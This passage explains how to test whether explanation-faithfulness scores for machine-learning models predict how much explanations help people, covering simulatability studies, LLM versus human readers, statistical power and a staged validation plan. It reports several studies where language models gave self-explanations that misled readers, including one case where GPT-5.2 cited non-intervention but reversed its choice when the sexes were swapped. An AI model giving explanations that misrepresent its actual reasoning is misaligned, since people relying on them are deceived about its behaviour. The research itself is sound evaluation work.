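(accuracy of a student trained with explanations) − (accuracy of a student trained without them)

Accuracy here is the share of new cases on which the student's prediction matches the teacher's. As in Colin and colleagues' experiment with people, the student gets explanations during training but not during the test, so the explanations can't give away the answer.

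The teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation method picked out the 10% of words it ranked as most important. In one version, the researchers trained the student to direct its attention, the network's own weighting of words, towards those words. In another, the student had to learn to predict the highlighted words as well as the teacher's answer. These are some results from the first version, after training on 2,000 reviews, with two standard faithfulness scores for the same explanations:

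| Explanation | Student's accuracy | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | – | – |
| Random words | 92.4% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 92.6% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Size of the gradient | 92.4% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 95.2% | 0.11 | 0.28 |

LIME had the best faithfulness scores but did not help this student. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME learns from texts with words missing, which resemble the texts used to calculate the two scores. Across all their students and tasks, the rank correlation between benefit and faithfulness score averaged 0.39. The scores were therefore somewhat predictive of which explanations would help a student, but the top-scoring method was a poor choice.

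Attention-based explanations also did well with an LSTM student that had no attention mechanism. This matters because they might have an unfair advantage with a student that learns by adjusting its attention. With 4,000 reviews, the LSTM student's accuracy rose from 71.1% without explanations to 78.1% with attention-based ones. Using random words as explanations raised it to 75.8%, although this gain was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from having an extra task to learn, whatever the words were, so this kind of test needs a placebo as much as an experiment with people does.

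Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on 30 crowd workers. Each studied 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and explanations, then predicted the teacher's answers for 20 new reviews without explanations. Half the reviews were ones the teacher had got wrong. People who had seen LIME's words were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 75% for random words. None of the differences was significant. Ten people per group are too few to rule out a benefit from attention, but the experiment gives no sign that the best method for teaching models was also the best for people.

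### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also explain its answers in words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an explanation lets a reader infer how the model would answer other questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader.

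The test starts with a language model writing related questions. Readers then decide which of those questions the explanation implies an answer to, and what the answer is. Two scores follow:

- Precision = (inferred answers that match the model's) ÷ (all inferred answers).
- Generality = 1 − (the average similarity between the questions that readers could answer).

On yes-or-no questions that require some factual reasoning, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had a precision of between 81% and 84%. It made little difference whether the models gave their reasoning before answering or justified the answer afterwards.

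An explanation can be true and coherent and still have poor precision. GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked about pork belly, it said that this wasn't hard to find there, contrary to what its explanation implied. Across all the explanations, precision correlated with people's ratings of plausibility at only about 0.02. The raters' judgements correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noisy ratings don't explain the result.

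Precision doesn't show how much an explanation helped, because the readers were never tested without one. On yes-or-no questions, a reader who knew only the model's first answer might also have predicted many of its other answers.

### How much self-explanations helped other models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies the missing comparison. The researchers gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. They then took a second description from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second question, once knowing only the first question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. The measure is normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

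NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has supplied 10 of the 30 missing percentage points, so the NSG is 33%. A negative NSG means that explanations made predictions worse.

The test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. The average NSG varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

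About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men because swerving would have killed four women, and it cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Nothing in the first explanation suggested that sex mattered. This case was not typical, though, as misleading explanations on a dataset about income were no more common when the person's race or sex changed than when it stayed the same.

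A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so some wrong predictions result from this variation rather than from the explanation. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 36%, and even a reader who always knew its most likely answer could have reached only 78%. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on a single run.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, even though the unrelated model had no access to the original model's workings. The readers seem to have benefited mostly from a sensible reason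 for the answer, which another capable model could also supply.

### When faithfulness means helping someone predict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines faithfulness as how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior. Its score is therefore almost a measure of usefulness when the user's task is also prediction, although a false explanation can still score well.

Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone who lives in the north of town, but its explanation of one rejection blames a low income. Researchers test the explanation on 100 similar applications:

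| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| North (rejected) | 40 | 10 |
| South (approved) | 10 | 40 |

Without the explanation, a reader might assume that everyone gets the same answer as the first applicant and would be right 50 times. A reader who believes the explanation would predict rejection for low incomes and approval for higher ones, and would be right 80 times. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 60%, well above the score of any of the 18 language models, even though earning more would not get the first applicant the loan.

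The researchers could expose the false explanation by changing only the applicant's income. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead uses real cases, partly because artificial changes can produce impossible ones, such as patients with inconsistent medical details. However, features that are correlated in the data may also change together in the test, so a reader can predict well for the wrong reason.

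### Readers who already know the answer

A language model may also predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would match its output only 50% of the time. On several datasets, the language models matched it more than 70% of the time when they knew only the names of the classes, so they must have anticipated at least two fifths of its mistakes without seeing any of its predictions.

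Adding explanations changed most predictions very little. In one test, readers had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the concept it linked to dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Readers scored 71.2% with either description. Explanations helped most on a harder task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance.

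An earlier test, *ConSim* (2025), replaced the names of the classes with labels such as "Class 1" to try to make readers use the explanations. Poché and colleagues got around this with sham explanations that only named the predicted class, for example "surgeon". These revealed what each label meant but nothing about how the classifier worked, yet they scored higher than every genuine method that explains predictions through concepts.

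Both problems make a simulated reader a poor substitute for a person who has to learn how an unfamiliar model works. Poché and colleagues recommend difficult or novel tasks, more cases where the classifier is wrong, several different readers, and a sham explanation as a control. They used fairly small language models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also get more answers right without them.

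Results depend on the choice of models and tasks. In *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated test on two older language models, none of four explanation methods improved predictions on average.

### Do language-model readers resemble people?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4's inferences with people's, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 versus 0.50). On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.30 versus 0.27), so the researchers used it as the only reader for that task. But matching people is a low standard on that task, because they agreed so little with one another.

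*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with language models as the participants. In the original experiment, people saw explanations of an app's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted further decisions by the app and said how confident they felt. The best two of seven language models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. They did best on prediction and worst on confidence. Larger models' responses were not always closer to people's. The original results may also have been in the models' training data.

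*ConSim* cites this work as evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to agree with those from people. One experiment is weak support, especially since the six-out-of-nine figure comes from the most successful models.

The most direct comparison is in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where volunteers and language models predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The 28 volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up question.

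The language models gained far more than the volunteers. Averaged over explanations from GPT-4 and two other models, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger reader and 31 for the weaker one. Part of the difference may be because the language models could respond that there was too little information to guess, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. On the questions that people answered, the language-model reader made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Testing these explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated their benefit to the volunteers.

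## How to test whether a score predicts a use

Since simulated users can overestimate how much explanations help, a faithfulness score has to be tested against people's performance. Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as tumour growth that researchers use because it takes years to find out whether patients live longer. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) gives the example of bevacizumab, which regulators approved for a type of breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the cancer's progression by 5.9 months. Later studies found that it improved neither survival nor quality of life, and the approval ended in 2011.

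### Setting up the experiment

A test of a faithfulness score needs five decisions before anyone takes part:

1. Name the user, the task and the outcome. "Auditors decide which credit models penalise a stand-in for ethnicity, and we count correct verdicts" is specific enough. "Explanations help people understand models" isn't.
2. Fix the score and its settings, including what replaces a removed feature and how many features the computer removes.
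3. Choose the controls. One group should get no explanation and another a placebo. A third could get a simple alternative, such as the most similar past cases.
4. Decide when people see the explanations. If the outcome is what they have learned about the model, hide the explanations during the test. If they would have the explanations in front of them at work, leave them visible.
5. Assign people to groups at random, and write down the analysis in advance.

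Fixing the score in advance matters because there are many to choose from. A researcher who tries five scores with four replacement values each has 20 chances to find a relationship. If none of the 20 predicts performance and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Kemp and Prasad describe the same problem in cancer research, where people try many cut-offs for a surrogate until one happens to work.

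*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) shows how much a placebo can matter. Pointing out the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest made predictions of a language model's answers 16.9 percentage points more accurate, while pointing out a random sentence made them 4.5 points more accurate. Without this placebo, the attribution method would have received credit for the whole improvement, even though a random choice produced about a quarter of it.

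The analysis has to allow for people who answer many questions. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs, and analysed the errors with this model:

error = average + effect of the explanation + effect of the true age + this participant + this photograph + chance

The analysis includes terms for the participant and the photograph because ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from ten people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, 828 answers from 83 people contain about as much information as 828 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 436 independent answers.

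### Three correlations that inform different decisions

"The score correlates with usefulness" can mean three things:

| Correlation | What each point on the graph represents | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Across methods | One method's average score, and people's average performance with it | Which method to build into a tool |
| Across individual explanations | One explanation's score, and the performance of people who saw it | Whether to show a particular explanation or withhold it |
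| Across tasks | The average score on one task, and how much explanations helped there | Whether to offer explanations for a new task |

A score can be good for choosing between systems or methods but poor for judging their individual outputs, or the reverse. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives an example from machine translation. BLEU, a score based on the phrases a translation shares with a human one, correlated above 0.9 with people's judgements of whole translation systems but below 0.5 with their judgements of single sentences, so it was a poor way to find a system's bad translations. Kares and colleagues' experiment suggested the opposite pattern for the deletion score, which did not identify the best heatmap method but was related to performance within two of the three methods.

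The correlation across individual cases also matters to anyone who trains a system to improve its score. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a study of computer-generated stories, uses the correlation within each story prompt to judge whether a score is suitable for training systems, and the correlation across systems' averages to judge whether it is suitable for comparing them.

Medical researchers require evidence at two levels. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, calls for evidence on whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The evidence about treatments corresponds to the correlation across methods. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints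 in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, consider the evidence about treatments more important for deciding which treatments to fund.

Colin and colleagues plotted deletion scores against Utility for six methods on three tasks together, so their graph mixed the correlation across methods with the correlation across tasks. Subtracting each task's average deletion score and average Utility from that task's values would leave only the differences between methods.

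### How many cases are enough?

A correlation across methods has only as many cases as there are methods, no matter how many people take part. To be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed about 0.81 with six methods, or about 0.47 with 18 independent cases. Colin and colleagues' 18 pairs are not independent, because the same six methods and three networks recur, so their threshold is higher than 0.47.

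The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r is approximately:

n = 3 + (2.8 ÷ artanh r)²

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and artanh(0.5) is about 0.549. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 therefore takes about 29 cases. None of the experiments with people described so far has compared that many methods.

Noise makes the problem worse. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, and we can estimate it by measuring twice and correlating the results. A true correlation appears smaller when either measurement is unreliable:

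observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of people's results)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.35 = 0.35. Testing twice as many people on each explanation would raise the second reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the observed correlation to 0.41. The table shows approximately how often studies of different sizes would detect the relationship:

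| Independent cases | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of detecting 0.6 | Chance of detecting 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 25% | 10% |
| 18 | 0.47 | 78% | 30% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 95% | 48% |
| 60 | 0.25 | Over 99% | 80% |

A developer should correct the correlation only for noise in people's results, because the score will still be noisy when the developer uses it to choose a method. If the score's reliability is 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.6 × √0.7 ≈ 0.50 in practice.

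Comparing only similar methods also hides a relationship. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across all methods, but a study includes only good ones, whose scores vary half as much. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those methods will be:

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ √(1 − 0.6² + 0.6² × 0.5²) = 0.35

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, a standard score for computer-written summaries. When they compared only pairs of systems with the small differences in score that are common in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with people's judgements was close to zero. A validation study should therefore include some poor methods but also report how well the score separates the good ones, since developers have to choose between the good ones.

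### What a null result can show

A correlation is easier to interpret as a success rate. If scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve, the chance that the better-scoring of two randomly chosen methods is also the more useful one is:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

This gives 50% for a correlation of 0, 70% for 0.6, 82% for 0.85 and 90% for 0.95.

If a study of six methods finds a correlation of exactly zero between a score and people's results, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.81 to 0.81. The score might therefore pick the better of two methods 80% of the time or only 20%, so the study can't show that the score is useless. If people's results are also noisy, the study can't even rule out that the score predicts usefulness perfectly.

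With 18 independent cases, the interval would run from −0.47 to 0.47. If people's results had a reliability of 0.5, the upper limit after correction would be 0.47 ÷ √0.5 = 0.66. An upper limit of 0.66 would show that the score shouldn't replace experiments with people, though the score might still be worth using to discard the worst methods.

Two unrelated rankings of three methods agree completely one time in six. Biessmann and Refiano compared three methods in their 2021 experiment. They showed 62 people photographs of faces with most pixels hidden, leaving visible only those that a method ranked highest, and asked whether each face was happy or angry. People did best with Guided Backprop and worst with plain gradients. The researchers also scored the methods by running a network on the same partly hidden photographs, but its results did not clearly separate the methods. The score therefore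 did not reflect the differences in people's performance. The experiment did not test how well a score that varied more clearly would predict those differences.

Positive results from small studies call for the same caution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), the paper that introduced infidelity, reports that the score broadly matched the accuracy of 16 people who used four kinds of explanation. With only four kinds to compare, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Small studies also exaggerate the relationships they detect. If the true correlation is 0.6, for example, a study of six methods can find a significant correlation only when chance raises the measured value above 0.81.

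### Damaging explanations on purpose

Explanation methods differ in coarseness, length and format as well as faithfulness. Comparing more methods would make the correlation between faithfulness and performance more precise, but it would not isolate the effect of faithfulness. A better test is to use a single method and damage its explanations by known amounts without changing how they look. If performance falls to the level of people with no explanation, faithfulness was necessary for the benefit. If many people still fail with an undamaged explanation, faithfulness was not sufficient.

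Baer and colleagues' experiment with shifted heatmaps is the closest to this design. During practice, the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably better than guessing by the seventh curve, while the other groups never were. In the final test, nobody whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct got more than 75% of the predictions right, but many people with fully correct heatmaps also did little better than guessing. On this task, people seem to have needed a fairly correct explanation to do well, but having one was not enough.

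The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. It was also too small to settle whether a slight loss of correctness matters. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 17 percentage points in people's accuracy, but in the fully correct group it was 24. Reliably detecting the 6.6-point drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% correctness would have taken about 125 people per group instead of 51.

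Chu and colleagues found a much smaller effect on a task that people could do without explanations, guessing a person's age from a photograph. Every group below except the first saw guesses from the same model. Some groups also saw a heatmap from that model, from a different model trained to rely partly on the background, or from a program that highlighted random areas near the edge.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
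|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and the other model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The errors are in the order we would expect if faithfulness helped, but the differences between the heatmaps were not significant. The published intervals do not rule out that the real heatmap reduced error by over a year more than the random one. People rated the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the real ones. Participants could judge the face themselves and use the model's guess, so they had little need for a heatmap. Damaging an explanation can show whether it is useful only if people need the explanation to do the task.

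*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that depended on the explanation. In one, people had to decide whether a doctor treating imaginary aliens had used a forbidden trait, a task similar to checking whether a lender has used ethnicity. The explanation was a list of numbers showing how much each trait counted. One version was as faithful as possible. The others were less faithful so that they could use fewer traits, stay the same for similar patients, or both.

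People with the most faithful version did significantly better than each of the other groups. The forbidden trait often had a small effect, and the simplified versions could leave it out. One participant noticed that the explanation gave the trait a weight of zero even in practice cases where the doctor had used it.

When people instead had to predict how a change in one measurement would affect a patient's risk, they did best with explanations that stayed the same for similar patients. The risk followed a long-term trend with small ups and downs, and the most faithful explanation described the nearest up or down. Across all participants, the advantage was significant only over explanations that used few traits. In the better-performing half of each group, it was also significant over the most faithful explanations. But selecting people by their results can exaggerate such differences, and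 the groups had only about ten people each. Nofshin and colleagues had also chosen test cases on which a simulated user showed the effect. Their results show that faithfulness can matter more for one task than another, but not how large the difference usually is.

Researchers also have to check what the damage is measured against. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) improved people's performance by correcting heatmaps of blurred photographs (*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*). But they counted a heatmap as faithful if it resembled the one for the sharp photograph, so a heatmap that correctly showed what a network had used in the blurred version could count as unfaithful.

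None of these experiments tested whether a standard score such as deletion detects the damage. Baer and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this because it had no model from which to calculate the score. A full test needs a real model with a known fault, so that researchers can see whether the score falls when people's performance does.

### A plan for a bias-finding tool

Suppose a company makes a tool that helps auditors examine credit models. For each model, the tool shows a bar chart of how much each feature affects decisions, next to each feature's correlation with ethnicity. The developers want to use deletion scores to choose between future versions of the chart, without testing each one on people.

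The researchers train 20 credit models, all of which approve a smaller share of minority applicants. Ten penalise a feature that stands in for ethnicity, such as a postcode. In the other ten, the gap comes entirely from differences in income and debt. Participants decide which models penalise such a feature and name it. They all see the approval rates and the correlations, so the experiment measures what the chart adds to that information. The main outcome is the percentage of models they classify correctly, and naming the right feature is a separate outcome.

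The researchers damage a chart by mixing its bars with those from an unrelated model, then rescaling them so that all the charts look alike. The placebo is a chart made entirely from the unrelated model.

| Stage | Participants | What the researchers compare | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Deletion scores of charts with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% unrelated content | The score worsens at each step |
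| 2 | 390 people with statistical training, in six groups | The same four charts, a list of similar applications, and no explanation | The correct chart beats the placebo and no explanation, and accuracy falls with damage |
| 3 | 1,200 similar people, 60 for each of 20 versions of the tool | Deletion score and average accuracy across versions | The correlation is at least 0.92 |
| 4 | 34 professional auditors | The best-scoring version and one with a middling score | The auditors do better with the best-scoring version |

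The group size in stage 2 comes from a standard calculation. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, each group needs 2 × (2.8 × 20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. This is rounded up to 65. The analysis would follow Chu and colleagues' model, with terms for each participant and each credit model, but would predict the odds of a correct verdict instead of the size of an error.

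Stage 4 needs fewer people because each auditor uses both versions, on different credit models and in random order. The sample size is based on the assumption that the difference between an auditor's two results also has a standard deviation of 20 points.

The pass mark in stage 3 is based on a standard from IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments. According to Kemp and Prasad, IQWiG regards a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but 0.85 is easy to interpret here because someone using a score with that correlation would pick the better of two versions 82% of the time.

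If the versions' true averages have a standard deviation of 8 points, about the same as in Baer and colleagues' four groups, then 60 people per version give a reliability of 8² ÷ (8² + 20² ÷ 60) = 0.91. A true correlation of 0.85 would then appear as 0.81. For the lower end of the interval to reach 0.81 with 20 versions, the observed correlation must be at least 0.92. Even a score with a true correlation of 0.97 would have only about an even chance of meeting this standard.

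Medical researchers have met such a standard. Taylor and colleagues report that in 66 trials of kidney treatments, a treatment's effect on the rate of decline in kidney function accounted for 97% of the variation in its effect on serious outcomes such as kidney failure. But many surrogates fall short. Kemp and Prasad cite a review of cancer research in which only 23% of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival had a correlation of 0.85 or more.

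If the deletion score passed all four stages, the developers could use it alone to choose between new versions of the same kind of chart, for the same task and within the range of scores they had tested. If the correlation in stage 3 were lower but clearly positive, they could use the score to discard weak versions and test the rest on people.

A pass would not cover a new kind of explanation, such as counterfactuals. Taylor and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol, which is a valid surrogate for deaths from heart disease with statins but seems to predict them less well with fibrates, another class of drugs. The developers would also need to repeat the test if they began training the tool to improve its deletion score, because the training could raise the score in ways that don't help auditors.
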